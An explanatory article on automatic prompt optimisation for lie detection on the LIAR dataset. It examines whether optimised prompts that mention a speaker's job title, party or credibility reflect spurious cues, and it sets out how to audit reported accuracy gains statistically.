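# Source credibility and job title in automatically optimised prompts: testing for spurious cues

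## How a prompt search came to ask for a speaker's job title

Prompt optimisation is an automatic search that rewrites an instruction to a language model and keeps the versions that score best on examples. Engineers use it because small changes in wording can change a model's results a lot, and testing them by hand is slow. The searches produce ordinary English, so anyone can read the winning instruction and see what the model is meant to consider.

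Researchers have run several of these searches on one collection of political statements to find instructions that help a model separate false claims from true ones. Some of the resulting instructions unexpectedly tell the model to weigh who is speaking, including the speaker's job title, home state and party, or the speaker's "credibility" and "bias". A speaker's office may carry information about whether a claim is true. It may also be linked to truth in this collection only because of an accident in how the collection was put together. Or the extra words may have no effect on the model, and the score rose for some other reason. An audit has to distinguish between these possibilities, starting with how the words got into the instruction.

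### Prompts, labels and scores

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. A developer can use one as a classifier by giving it an instruction, called the prompt, and an item to classify. For example, the prompt might ask whether a statement is a lie, and the developer takes the model's continuation ("Yes" or "No") as the verdict. A prompt feature is a consideration that the prompt tells the model to weigh.

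Scoring a prompt requires labelled data, which are items with the right answer already recorded. Accuracy is the share of items on which the verdict matches the label. F1 measures performance on one class, here the lies. It combines precision $P$, the share of "lie" verdicts that are right, with recall $R$, the share of actual lies that the model catches, as $F_1 = 2PR/(P+R)$. If half the items are lies, a prompt that makes the model answer "Yes" (meaning "lie") every time has an accuracy of 0.50 and an F1 of 0.67, so a reader can infer little about one score from the other.

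A careful search splits its labelled data into a selection set, used to compare prompts, and a held-out test set, which plays no part in writing or choosing them. Only a score on the test set shows how well a prompt does on statements not used in the search.

### ProTeGi's loop

Pryzant, Iter and colleagues (2023) introduced a prompt search called ProTeGi in *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search*. The name borrows from the usual way of training a neural network, in which a program works out which changes to the network's numbers would increase the error (the gradient) and moves the numbers the other way. Similarly, in ProTeGi a language model describes what is wrong with a prompt, and a second request to a model produces a prompt without that fault.

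In each round, the program runs the current prompt on a random batch of 64 labelled examples and collects the items that the model got wrong. It shows a language model the prompt and these errors, in groups of four, and asks for reasons why the prompt "could have gotten these examples wrong". Each group yields four critiques. The program then gives the model the prompt, the errors and one critique, and gets back a rewritten prompt. It also asks for two paraphrases of each rewrite. This produces many candidates, and the program draws eight at random for each parent prompt.

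The remaining step is selection. Scoring every candidate on all the data would cost too much, so ProTeGi treats the choice as a bandit problem, after the gambler who must find the best of several slot machines without wasting coins on the bad ones. In the version that did well, the program next tests the candidate with the highest value of

$$Q_t(p) + c\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N_t(p)}}$$

where $Q_t(p)$ is the candidate's estimated score so far, $N_t(p)$ the number of examples already spent on it, $t$ the count of steps and $c$ a constant that Pryzant and colleagues set to 2. The second term is large for a candidate with few tests behind it, which therefore gets another chance. Four prompts survive into the next round, and the search runs for six rounds. The selection rule matters: on the political statements, with 25 evaluations per prompt, it led to an F1 of 0.66, against 0.59 when the program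 spread the same budget evenly.

The model that writes a critique receives the prompt, the failed items and the correct labels, but no explanation of why each label is correct. The request is worded as if the prompt is at fault, so the model will always give some reason. Nobody checks that reason on its own. The only test is the later score of the rewritten prompt, which reflects all the changes together.

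### The senator from Texas

The political statements come from LIAR, a dataset of 12,836 short claims from the US fact-checking site PolitiFact (Wang, 2017, *Liar, Liar Pants on Fire*). The site's editors rate claims for truthfulness, and LIAR has six ratings, from "pants on fire" to "true". The prompt searches use two labels because they need a yes-or-no task. A machine-learning engineer wrote ProTeGi's starting prompt in one quick pass, instructing the model to answer Yes for a lie and No for anything else, based on "the Context and other information".

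Pryzant and colleagues show one error the model made with this prompt, along with the critique and rewritten prompt that the search produced in response. The statement is that small businesses are going out of business in record numbers. The speaker's job title is listed as senator, the state as Texas, the party as Republican and the context as a speech at Liberty University. The model answered No, but the label was Yes. According to the critique, the prompt was at fault because it did not mention "the speaker's potential biases or agenda", which could influence the truth of what the speaker says. The rewritten prompt instructed the model to base its answer on the context, the sources referenced and the "potential biases of the speaker".

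Contorno (2015), in *Ted Cruz*, checked the claim for PolitiFact against Census Bureau data on firms with fewer than 500 employees. Closures peaked in 2009, at nearly 500,000, and by 2012 had fallen back to about their 2005 level. As a share of all small firms, they had been higher still in the late 1970s and early 1980s. Contorno rated the claim False because of these figures, not the senator's agenda. A critique that fitted this error would have included an instruction to test phrases like "record numbers" against historical figures, which concerns the statement and would apply to any speaker.

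The word "lie" in the prompt may be part of the problem. PolitiFact rates whether a claim is accurate, but a lie, in the everyday sense, also requires a speaker who means to deceive. It is therefore somewhat reasonable for a critique of a prompt about lies to bring up motives. Pryzant and colleagues considered the critique sensible, writing that a speaker's agenda or bias may strongly influence the "propensity to lie".

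In this example, at least, the idea of considering the speaker's bias came from the critique. Two rival methods started from the same prompt, and neither produced a candidate that mentions the speaker's bias. One method only paraphrases, and its candidate mentions "the Context and any additional information available". The other cuts up and rearranges phrases, and its candidate is barely grammatical.

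The rewritten prompt also reverses the meaning of Yes, which now means that the statement is true, whereas in the starting prompt it meant that the statement was a lie. A model that followed the new instruction faithfully would lose a point for every correct judgement. A reader looking only for the speaker's biases could easily miss this reversal, which is a reason not to assume that someone thought an optimised prompt through.

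### BO-LLM's way of choosing

Ballew, Wang and Ren (2025), in *LLM Based Bayesian Optimization for Prompt Search*, kept ProTeGi's method of producing candidate prompts but replaced its method of choosing among them. Their program, BO-LLM, takes the three best prompts so far, collects errors, gets four critiques of each prompt, turns each critique into one edit, and makes two paraphrases of each edit. BO-LLM's critic can therefore attribute errors to anything that ProTeGi's critic tends to.

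The new part is Bayesian optimisation, a method for finding the best setting of something when each test takes a lot of time or resources. It fits a statistical model to the results so far, then uses the model to predict how well untried settings would do and how uncertain each prediction is. BO-LLM's model is a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar prompts have similar scores, so BO-LLM needs a measure of how similar two prompts are.

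It does not compare their words. The program runs each prompt on a fixed control batch of 75 labelled statements and writes down the verdicts as a row of 75 zeros and ones, $\hat{y}_p$. The similarity of two prompts is then

$$k(p_i,p_j)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert \hat{y}_{p_i}-\hat{y}_{p_j}\rVert^2}{2R}\right)$$

with $R$ set to 1. For rows of zeros and ones, the squared distance is just the number of statements on which the two prompts lead to different verdicts. If they differ on one statement, the similarity is about 0.61. If they differ on ten, it is below 0.01, and the Gaussian process treats the prompts as practically unrelated.

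To predict a new prompt's accuracy, the program starts from its accuracy on the 75 control statements, $m(p)$, and adds a correction:

$$\mu(p)=m(p)+\mathbf{k}_p^{\top}(\mathbf{K}+\sigma_\varepsilon^2 I)^{-1}(\mathbf{a}-\mathbf{m})$$

Here $\mathbf{a}$ contains the earlier prompts' scores on a second batch of 50 statements, $\mathbf{m}$ their scores on the control batch, $\mathbf{k}_p$ the new prompt's similarities to the earlier prompts, and $\mathbf{K}$ the earlier prompts' similarities to one another, while $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ allows for noise. The prediction goes up if similar prompts did better on the second batch than on the control batch. If the new prompt resembles none of the earlier ones, the correction is zero and the prediction is the new prompt's accuracy on 75 statements.

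BO-LLM then picks the candidate with the highest upper confidence bound, $\mu(p)+\kappa\sigma(p)$, where $\sigma(p)$ is the uncertainty of the prediction. The weight $\kappa$ falls from 2.0 to 0.5 over ten rounds, so the program favours uncertain candidates early on and more predictable ones later. It tests the chosen candidate on the batch of 50, stores the result and begins again.

The Gaussian process has no access to a prompt's wording. It treats two prompts that produce the same 75 verdicts as the same point, even if only one of them names the speaker's party. If "party affiliation" survives the search, that shows only that the prompt containing those words scored well on small batches.

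Ballew and colleagues also found reversed labels. On LIAR, it was "not uncommon" for the model to write a candidate prompt that swapped the two answers. Most of these prompts scored badly and were dropped, but occasionally one scored well by luck and became a parent of later prompts. The researchers' program checks for these cases by comparing each candidate's pattern of mistakes with that of a reference prompt.

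### Four prompts and their scores

Ballew and colleagues print four stages of one search on LIAR, which started from ProTeGi's instruction.

| Round | What the prompt tells the model to weigh | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | the context "and other information" | 0.470 |
| 1 | the context, and the individual's job title, state and party affiliation | 0.535 |
| 3 | the source's job title, state, party affiliation and context, plus "the credibility and bias of the source" | 0.540 |
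| 5 | "content and factual accuracy", as well as "the credibility and bias of the source" | 0.570 |

Accuracy rises by 0.100 from the first row of the table to the last, or 21.3% of the starting value. Ballew and colleagues say the search adds "task-relevant features" that progressively improve accuracy, and they list job title and party affiliation first among them. At face value, the table supports that reading. The largest single increase, 0.065, comes when the prompt first names the three attributes.

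Still, some details don't fit well with the idea that naming the speaker's job title, state and party helped. The sentence about credibility and bias appears in round 3, when the score rises by only 0.005. By round 5 the prompt no longer mentions job title, state or party, yet it gets the highest score of all. If naming them helped, dropping them should have lowered the score, unless the word "credibility" has the same effect. But the round 5 prompt also adds factual accuracy and asks whether the statement is "false", where earlier prompts asked whether it was a "lie". With so many changes at once, the last gain of 0.030 can't be attributed to any one of them. Ballew and colleagues also saw accuracy vary by 5–10% when they reran an identical prompt, so even the ranking of the prompts is provisional.

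Other searches on this dataset have, like BO-LLM, produced prompts that mention the speaker. *Self-Supervised Prompt Optimization* (2025) reports a LIAR prompt that includes the speaker's possible biases or motivations. *C-MOP* (Yan, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives one optimised prompt that bases the judgement on job title, state, party and context, and another that ends by telling the model to ignore the speaker's identity.

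### What the classifier gets to see

None of these prompts sends the model out to look anything up. The model works from its own stored knowledge and from the record in front of it, and the record has a fixed format. The example that Ballew and colleagues give concerns a Texas group called Annie's List. Set against the information that LIAR offers, it looks like this:

| Information in LIAR | In the model's input? | Value in the example |
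|---|---|---|
| Statement | yes | the group supports third-trimester abortions on demand |
| Job title | yes | State representative |
| State | yes | Texas |
| Party | yes | republican |
| Context | yes | a mailer |
| Subject | no | |
| Speaker's name | no | |
| Speaker's past ratings | no | |

Job title, state and party are source attributes, meaning facts about a statement's speaker rather than its content. They were in the input from round 0, and "other information" in the starting prompt can only refer to them, since the record contains nothing else besides the statement and the context. The round 1 prompt therefore just named information that the model already had and was already allowed to use. The round 5 prompt no longer named these attributes, but they remained in the record, at most three lines below the statement.

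The name "context" is slightly misleading, because the field holds only a short description of the occasion, such as a mailer or a speech, and none of the surrounding text. A model cannot check a claim against that description.

The missing rows matter more for the word "credibility". Source credibility is how far a speaker's statements deserve belief, and one can judge it from a record or infer it from other attributes. LIAR does contain a record. Its field list on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets, includes five columns that count a speaker's past ratings. For Mitt Romney, Wang gives 19 statements rated "pants on fire", 32 "false", 34 "barely true", 58 "half true" and 33 "mostly true". Wang also warns that these totals include the statement under judgement. Using them unadjusted would cause leakage, meaning that the input would give the classifier information about the correct label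 that would be absent in real use. The input format used in the prompt searches omits these columns and the speaker's name. When a prompt tells the model to consider the source's credibility, the input therefore contains no record from which to judge it.

The model therefore has to infer the speaker's credibility. It can use the statement itself, since a sweeping or implausible claim may make its speaker look unreliable, but then "credibility" is just another name for a judgement about content. It can also use what it has learned about state representatives, Texans or Republicans in general. The venue offers another hint, if the model has learned that people make claims less carefully in campaign mailers than in, say, news conferences.

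The model can also infer who is speaking. The record in ProTeGi's example doesn't name the senator, but Texas had two Republican senators in 2015, and one of them, Ted Cruz, announced his presidential run at Liberty University. Contorno identifies the line as coming from that speech. Job title, state, party and venue together therefore act as a proxy for the name, meaning that they carry information about it. A model that makes the connection can use whatever its training data contained about Cruz, perhaps including PolitiFact's ruling on this sentence. For a little-known state representative quoted from a mailer, the model will usually have no such information and will fall back on the speaker's group.

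An accuracy figure does not distinguish between these routes, though some are much more reliable than others. A real track record is some evidence, a generalisation about Texans is much weaker evidence, and a remembered verdict is no use for judging a new claim.

Other researchers have used a different format. *Towards Reliable Misinformation Mitigation* (2023) drops all the speaker information from LIAR and classifies the statements alone.

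### Separate questions

Reading the round 1 prompt shows whether it names a politician's party, but not whether the classifier's verdicts depend on party. The verdicts may depend heavily on the word "republican" under the vague starting prompt, and they may not depend on party under a prompt that names it. Testing this requires changing the party in the record, leaving the statement alone and checking whether the verdict changes.

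Even if a speaker's party changes the classifier's verdicts, it may not make them more accurate. If including party turns as many right verdicts wrong as wrong verdicts right, accuracy stays the same and the dependence on party has only drawbacks. An auditor therefore needs to compare the classifier's accuracy with and without the attribute, on statements that the search did not use.

Asking for a speaker's job title could improve accuracy on LIAR without improving it elsewhere. Suppose PolitiFact's editors tended to check governors on all sorts of claims, but state representatives only when a claim sounded outrageous. Job title would then predict the label very well in LIAR but poorly in a random sample of political statements. It would be a spurious cue, meaning an attribute that predicts the label in one dataset for reasons that do not hold where the classifier will be used. Checking for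 this requires testing the prompt on data where the correlation between job title and label is different or absent.

Even if an attribute passes all these tests, it may be wrong for a fact-checker to use it. A true statement from a member of a party with a poor average record would start at a disadvantage because of what other people said. Whether that is acceptable is an ethical question, which accuracy scores cannot settle. *Towards Reliable Misinformation Mitigation* cites ethical issues with speakers' past records among its reasons for leaving speaker data out.

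## Checking that the gain is not noise or selection

Accuracy rose from 0.470 to 0.570 during BO-LLM's search, which also added words about the speaker to the prompt. An auditor should check whether the prompt really improved before asking what those words did. A score on a few dozen statements can be several points off by chance, and a search that keeps the best of many scores tends to keep those that chance has inflated.

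### The error in a single score

Suppose a prompt leads to the right verdict on a share $p$ of all political statements. On a random sample of $n$ statements its measured accuracy will miss $p$ by a typical amount, the standard error:

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With $p$ near one half, the standard error is about 7 percentage points for 50 statements and 3.5 for 200. BO-LLM compares prompts on a batch of 50, so about one score in three will be off by more than 7 points.

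The four scores in the table of prompts should come from a different set. Ballew and colleagues say they report accuracy on held-out test sets, but never give the sizes of those sets. An accuracy of 0.470 on the batch of 50 statements would mean 23.5 correct verdicts, so the scores can't come from one pass over the batch. All four are multiples of 0.005, which fits 200 or 400 statements.

An auditor can judge a gain by dividing it by its standard error, which for two independent scores is $\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_1^2+\mathrm{SE}_2^2}$. If the two prompts are equally good, the result, $z$, is above 1.96 or below −1.96 only 5% of the time, and researchers commonly use these values as their threshold.

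| Test statements | SE of the gain | $z$, whole search (0.470 to 0.570) | $z$, first step (0.470 to 0.535) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.10 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 200 | 0.05 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 400 | 0.035 | 2.8 | 1.8 |

With 200 statements, the whole gain barely passes the threshold. The gain from the first step, in which the prompt began to name job title, state and party, doesn't reach it in any row. These figures are valid only if nobody picked the prompts for their scores.

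### Why the winner's score is too high

If ten prompts all have a true accuracy of 0.50 and each is tested on 50 statements, the highest of the ten scores will on average be 1.54 standard errors, or about 11 points, above the truth, assuming their errors are independent. The search would report an accuracy of 0.61 for a prompt no better than the other nine. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. It can occur without any training of the model, as *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) points out, and it also affects researchers who choose between questionnaires by their scores on one labelled dataset.

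Eleven points is too much for a real search, because the candidates are rewrites of one another and run on the same statements. If the batch happens to contain many hard statements, every score drops, and no candidate gains on its rivals. Only the statements on which the candidates differ can produce a lucky winner. For $K$ equally good prompts, any two of which differ in correctness on a share $d$ of the statements, the winner's average excess is roughly

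$$\kappa_K\sqrt{\frac{d}{2n}}$$

where $\kappa_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ independent standard normal draws (1.03 for four, 1.54 for ten). Independent prompts at 50% accuracy have $d=0.5$, which gives the 11 points again. With $d=0.2$ the excess falls to 7 points, and with $d=0.05$ to about 3.

The formula is a special case of a model in Hu and Tang (2026), *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*. If the candidates also differ in true quality, part of the winner's lead is real. Hu and Tang had small models from the open Qwen family rewrite their own instructions, with four rewrites per round, and also scored every candidate on 600 held-out items. When the winner was chosen on 16 items, its real lead over the round's average was between 1% and 51% of its measured lead, depending on the setting.

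They then ran a pre-registered study. After up to 20 rounds of search on the same 16 items, the final prompt scored 13 to 20 points higher on those items than on held-out ones. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. In a secondary analysis with 64 items, the size closest to BO-LLM's 50, the excess that built up during the search was about 7 points. The tasks were sorting questions by type, sorting bank customers' queries and solving school mathematics problems, so the figures won't transfer exactly to detecting political lies.

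Another such weakness of BO-LLM is that it takes the errors shown to its critic from the same 50 statements it later uses to score the rewritten prompt. The rewritten prompt can therefore score higher because the critique fits quirks of those statements. Hu and Tang avoided this in their pre-registered runs by drawing the critic's examples from a separate pool.

A held-out test set removes all these biases, provided that nobody uses it to choose prompts. Ballew and colleagues plot the accuracy of the best prompt found up to each round. If they chose the best prompt using the same data they plot, the curve can't fall, so its rise is not evidence of progress. They don't state whether they chose using the evaluation batch or the test set. If they used the test set, their test scores are also subject to the winner's curse.

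### ProTeGi's best of four

Pryzant and colleagues are clearer about what they did. For each task they drew 50 examples for development and 150 for testing, ran the search, and reported the highest test score among the four prompts left at the end. They therefore used the test set to choose the prompt as well as to score it. If the four prompts were equally good, but any two differed in correctness on 20% of the test examples, the reported score would be nearly 3 points too high on average. (This calculation is for accuracy, and their main results are F1 scores, but the effect is similar.) They averaged over three trials, but this does not remove the bias because every trial contains it. The starting prompt is scored only once per trial, so comparing it with the best of four favours the optimised prompt.

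The rival searches are a fairer comparison, since they also end with several candidates. In an appendix, Pryzant and colleagues report 12 runs each on LIAR for ProTeGi and the method that only paraphrases. ProTeGi averaged 0.64, with a standard error of 0.005, and the paraphrasing method averaged 0.62, with a standard error of 0.007. That makes $z$ about 2.3, but the averages are rounded to two decimal places, so the unrounded value could be much higher or lower.

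These standard errors measure how much runs differ. They imply a spread of only 1.7 points between single ProTeGi runs, but drawing 150 new test statements for each run would alone cause a spread of nearly 4 points. The runs therefore probably shared their test statements, and if so, repeating the search 12 times doesn't show how well it would do on others. Even if the result is accurate, the critiques added only 2 points in total, including any effect of mentioning the speaker's bias. *Introducing MAPO* (2024), which describes a later search method, reports a failed attempt to reach ProTeGi's published LIAR performance using ProTeGi's public code.

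### Different scores from one prompt

Ballew and colleagues saw variation of up to 10% when they reran one prompt. If that figure is in percentage points, it is as large as the entire gain in their table. They attribute the variation to the model's nondeterminism, meaning that it can return different verdicts for identical input. If their runs also used different test statements, part of the variation is ordinary sampling error.

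In the comparison of the two searches, BO-LLM peaked at 58.5% and ProTeGi at 60.0%, but BO-LLM had the larger relative improvement, 32% against 27.7%. These figures imply that the shared starting prompt scored about 44% in BO-LLM's runs and 47% in ProTeGi's. BO-LLM's relative improvement was larger because the same prompt started from a lower score, even after averaging over three runs.

Reversed labels are another source of false gains. Swapping the meanings of Yes and No turns an accuracy of $a$ into $1-a$. On ETHOS, a hate-speech dataset where accuracy is around 95%, a swapped prompt would score about 5% and the optimiser would discard it at once. Ballew and colleagues saw no such problem on ETHOS. On LIAR, accuracy is so close to one half that a swap changes it little. A prompt with a true accuracy of 0.57 drops to 0.43 when swapped, and still has about an 8% chance of scoring 0.54 or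 more on a batch of 50.

Swapping the meanings of Yes and No can even raise accuracy. The starting prompt scored 0.470, so reversing all its verdicts would have given 0.530, almost the score of the prompt that first named the speaker's job title. All four printed prompts use Yes for a lie, so no swap occurred in the table. But an auditor should rule one out for any prompt with scores in this range, for instance by running the prompt on a dozen statements that are obviously true or false.

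### What one fixed answer would score

An optimised prompt should at least beat the accuracy of a classifier that always gives the more common answer. For LIAR, that baseline depends on how the six ratings are reduced to two. *A Benchmark Study of Machine Learning Models for Online Fake News Detection* (2019) counts the lowest three ratings, up to and including "barely true", as fake, which makes 56% of the statements true and 44% fake. If only the statements rated exactly "false" or "true" are kept, the test split tabulated in *Towards Reliable Misinformation Mitigation* has 249 false and 208 true statements, so 54% are false.

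Ballew and colleagues say they collapsed all six ratings, but not where they drew the line or what balance resulted. Pryzant and colleagues used a file of 4,000 statements and don't give its balance either. If the split in the middle applies to BO-LLM's test set, answering "not a lie" every time would score 0.56. The best prompt in the table, at 0.570, beats that by one point, or two statements in 200. The starting prompt is 9 points below it. *Towards Reliable Misinformation Mitigation* reports 62% on the split in the middle for the best earlier classifiers without speaker data.

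A prompt can also bring accuracy closer to this baseline without making the model any better at telling lies from truths. Suppose the model says "lie" on a share $s$ of the statements, regardless of whether they are lies. Since 44% of the statements are lies, its accuracy is $0.56-0.12s$. Saying "lie" three quarters of the time gives 0.470, the score before the prompt named job title, state and party. Saying it about a fifth of the time gives 0.535, the score after. So the first step could, in principle, come entirely from the model saying "lie" less often. Publishing the accuracy on lies and on true statements separately would settle this.

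F1 has a similar problem. Calling every statement a lie gives an F1 of 0.61 if 44% of the statements are lies and 0.71 if 54% are. ProTeGi's F1 on LIAR is 0.66, and this fixed answer would score higher on any file with more than about 49% lies.

### How often optimisation helps

How believable a reported gain is also depends on how often such searches succeed. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip*, ran six methods on four tasks, three times each, with Anthropic's Claude Haiku. The optimised prompts scored below the unoptimised ones in 35 of the 72 runs (49%), close to the 36 expected from coin tosses. On a second model, Amazon's Nova Lite, 14 of the 24 average scores were below the starting point, 3 equalled it and 7 were above.

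On one task, however, all six methods improved Claude Haiku's score, by up to 6.8 points. Zhang and colleagues conclude that optimisation helps only when a task rewards an output format that the model can produce but doesn't use by default. A Yes-or-No question about a political statement leaves little room for improvement through format. They studied systems that combine several model calls, so their results are indirect evidence about a single classifier.

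Other results are mixed too. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), which covers 141 optimisation runs on chess puzzles, some combinations of model and method returned the original prompt in all three attempts. *MAGE* (2026) reports that with 30 training items, well-designed fixed prompts beat every optimiser that works from critiques.

Some gains are real. Abraham, Arnal and Marie (2024), in *Prompt Selection Matters*, chose prompts on 400 labelled texts and measured accuracy on the rest of each dataset, usually thousands of texts. On detecting hateful tweets, their optimised prompt scored 67.9% against 57.0% for a simple one, with a standard error of about 1 point on each score. Their search only paraphrases, and the winning prompt is the same question in slightly different words, with no new consideration for the model to weigh, so a real gain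 of about 11 points can evidently come from wording alone.

The timing of a gain also matters. In Hu and Tang's runs, the first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, and on the question-sorting task 75 to 100% of first-round rewrites did. After that, only 4 to 39% of rewrites were improvements. ProTeGi's starting prompt for LIAR is also a single sentence written in a hurry, so one would expect a jump in round 1 whatever the rewrite mentioned.

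### A comparison that could settle it

The auditor first freezes the choice, settling on one final prompt before looking at the test statements. Then both the starting prompt and the final one run on the same fresh statements. Most of these will be uninformative, because both prompts get them right or both get them wrong. What counts is $b$, the number that only the new prompt gets right, and $c$, the number that only the old one does. McNemar's test asks whether $b$ and $c$ differ by more than a fair coin would allow, and for larger samples it amounts to

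$$z=\frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

On 200 statements, a rise from 0.470 to 0.570 means 20 more correct verdicts. If the two prompts differ in correctness on 40 statements, the better prompt is right on 30 of them and the other on 10, and an exact test gives a probability of about 0.002 for a split at least that uneven by chance. If they differ on 100, the split is 60 to 40 and the probability is about 0.06. The same two accuracies can be strong or weak evidence, and a reader can't tell which without the verdicts on individual statements, but Ballew and colleagues report only the accuracies.

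Each prompt should be run several times, given how much the scores varied in BO-LLM. Averaging the runs reduces noise from the model but not from the choice of statements, so three runs on 200 statements don't count as 600 statements. The whole search is also worth repeating, to see whether the gain and the words about the speaker reappear.

If the auditor tests several prompts rather than one, the threshold has to be stricter. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides 0.05 by the number of comparisons. Instead of 1.96, $z$ must then exceed 2.5 for the four prompts at the end of a ProTeGi search and 2.8 for ten rounds of BO-LLM. In *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, Gong and Wen (2026) tested 60 combinations of prompt feature and task type for a link with accuracy. Eleven passed the usual threshold, where chance alone would produce about three, but only two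 remained significant after a correction milder than Bonferroni's.

*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents SIREN, a protocol for reporting on the shortlist as a whole. SIREN fixes the candidates after the search, then repeatedly splits a separate pool of items in two. It uses one part to set each candidate's weight and the other to measure the result. This estimates how well the selection rule performs on new items, with an error range that includes the uncertainty of the selection.

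The remaining decision is how many statements to use. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain $\Delta$ at the usual threshold, when the two prompts differ in correctness on a share $q$ of the statements, one needs about

$$n=\frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{q}+0.84\sqrt{q-\Delta^2}\right)^2}{\Delta^2}$$

| True gain | $q$ = 10% | $q$ = 20% | $q$ = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 80 | 155 | 310 |
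| 5 points | 310 | 630 | 1,250 |
| 2 points | 1,960 | 3,920 | 7,850 |

Hu and Tang's rewrites changed correctness on very roughly 3 to 20% of items, so the middle column is a cautious choice for ordinary rewrites. By that column, ProTeGi's 150 test statements are enough to detect a 10-point gain but not a 5-point gain. LIAR's own test split, with 1,283 statements, is enough to detect a 5-point gain but not the 2-point difference between ProTeGi and paraphrasing.

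A smaller sample, such as 64 items, could still expose a gain that is mostly due to selection, though it couldn't confirm a modest one. In Hu and Tang's loops with 16 selection items, scoring the first and last prompts on 64 untouched items removed the average bias from the reported gain and cut its typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. For the 6.5-point gain in BO-LLM's first step, the formula gives about 370 statements at $q=20\%$. That estimate of the gain may itself be inflated, so it is safer to plan for 5 points, which requires 630 statements.

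## Testing whether the added words caused the gain

If the optimised prompt still beats the starting prompt on fresh statements, the gain is real, but the search changed many words at once, and the ones about the speaker may have contributed nothing. Judging whether the prompt's advice is sensible won't settle this, because researchers have found prompts that raise a score with false or irrelevant text. An auditor has to delete the words about the speaker, and also alter the information they refer to, and measure how accuracy changes.

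### Wrong answers and a false rule

The usual explanation for why searches like ProTeGi work is that the critic learns from the model's mistakes. If so, a critic given a wrong answer key should produce worse prompts. Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* on three datasets: expert-level science questions, arithmetic with made-up operators, and Web of Lies, a set of logic puzzles about who is telling the truth. Each search used 30 training questions, three at a time. In some runs the researchers replaced the correct answers with wrong ones, for example by marking the next option as correct.

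Melcer and colleagues ran each setting 30 times without validation, so that every rewrite replaced the old prompt, and five times with validation, where a rewrite had to beat the old prompt on 50 other questions. Wrong answers caused no significant loss of accuracy on any dataset. Leaving the answers out caused a significant loss only on the logic puzzles without validation. They think that the searches mostly add general advice, such as reasoning step by step or keeping answers short, and rarely add anything drawn from a particular question.

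This result is decent evidence for searches without validation, where 30 runs gave a 79% chance of detecting a large effect. Searches with validation had only five runs, which gave a 12% chance. ProTeGi and BO-LLM are closer to the searches with validation because both choose prompts by their scores on labelled statements, so correct labels may well matter to that choice. The result is more relevant to the critiques, and makes it plausible that a critique about a speaker's bias depends little on the labels.

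Melcer and colleagues also tested the sections of a puzzle prompt that had scored particularly well. They ran versions with one of the eight sections missing and versions with only one section left, five times each, and found that the third section mattered. It contains the claim that the puzzles "are ALWAYS designed to have definitive answers". That is false, since the correct answer is sometimes "unknown". But such cases are uncommon, and the model was answering "unknown" far too often, so practically banning that answer raised the score.

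The false rule came from a mistaken critique by a language model that graded the answers in this run without seeing the key. The grader declared a puzzle solvable when one person's honesty was impossible to determine. When the feedback contained the true answers, the searches typically produced a milder instruction to try several approaches before concluding "unknown". This advice was more accurate, but the model solving the puzzles often still answered "unknown" early and scored lower.

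A clause about a speaker's bias could work in a similar way on political statements, by making the model more or less likely to label them false, whoever the speaker is.

### Irrelevant text that raises accuracy

Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Prompts*, searched for prompts with no connection to the task. A language model wrote 24 candidates built on personas, rituals or tone, and a filter removed any containing words related to the task, such as "calculate" or "number" for mathematics problems. They kept the best five, had the model write 24 variations on them, and repeated this for three rounds. The table gives average accuracy over seven benchmarks. PromptWizard is an ordinary prompt search whose prompts can describe the task.

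| Model | Best of seven general-purpose prompts | PromptWizard | Irrelevant prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 43.8% | 39.6% | 42.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 37.9% | 34.1% | 37.7% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 49.4% | 58.1% | 57.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 60.1% | 68.0% | 73.2% |

Even gibberish prompts sometimes beat the best general-purpose prompt. They consisted mostly of digits, punctuation and consonants, with just enough English to specify the answer format. On expert-level science questions, the largest model scored 55.2% with gibberish prompts, 54.4% with readable but irrelevant prompts and 41.1% with the best general-purpose prompt. The smallest model did worse with gibberish (29.3%) than with the best general-purpose prompt (36.7%).

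Some of these gains may come from the format of the answers. With the general-purpose prompts, the largest model solved only 47 to 83% of grade-school mathematics problems, suspiciously low for a model of its size. Perhaps some answers ran too long or the scoring program couldn't read them. Both problems are less likely with Yes-or-No verdicts. The irrelevant prompts also worked poorly on tasks other than the ones they were found for. One that Batorski and colleagues found for OLMo on medical exam questions scored 14% on the grade-school problems, compared with 90% for a prompt found for those problems.

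This result matters for an audit because it shows that a clause can raise accuracy for reasons other than its meaning.

Gong and Wen used the logs of real searches to look for links between gains and particular kinds of edit. Their main analysis covers 2,095 consecutive rewrites, with a language model scoring each prompt for features like clarity and politeness. Two associations remained after their correction, both in tasks that require following a sequence of steps. Adding redundant or irrelevant information was associated with a loss of 6.0 points, and encouraging the model to monitor its own reasoning was associated with a gain of 6.2 points. Gong and Wen adjusted for the length of the earlier prompt and its room for improvement, among other things, but they don't treat the associations as causal, because optimisers change several features in one edit and tend to add some kinds of advice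 after a prompt has done badly.

None of these three studies tested source attributes. They show that a prompt's text is weak evidence of how the prompt works, so it is still unclear whether job title and party helped in BO-LLM's case.

### What other searches wrote for LIAR

Some other searches also arrive at the speaker's job title and bias, as one might expect if these really help with LIAR. But at least one of them, SPO (from *Self-Supervised Prompt Optimization*), can't have learned this from the labels because it doesn't use any. In each of its ten rounds, SPO draws three statements without their ratings. One language model rewrites the prompt using the current answers, and another compares the old and new answers and chooses between them.

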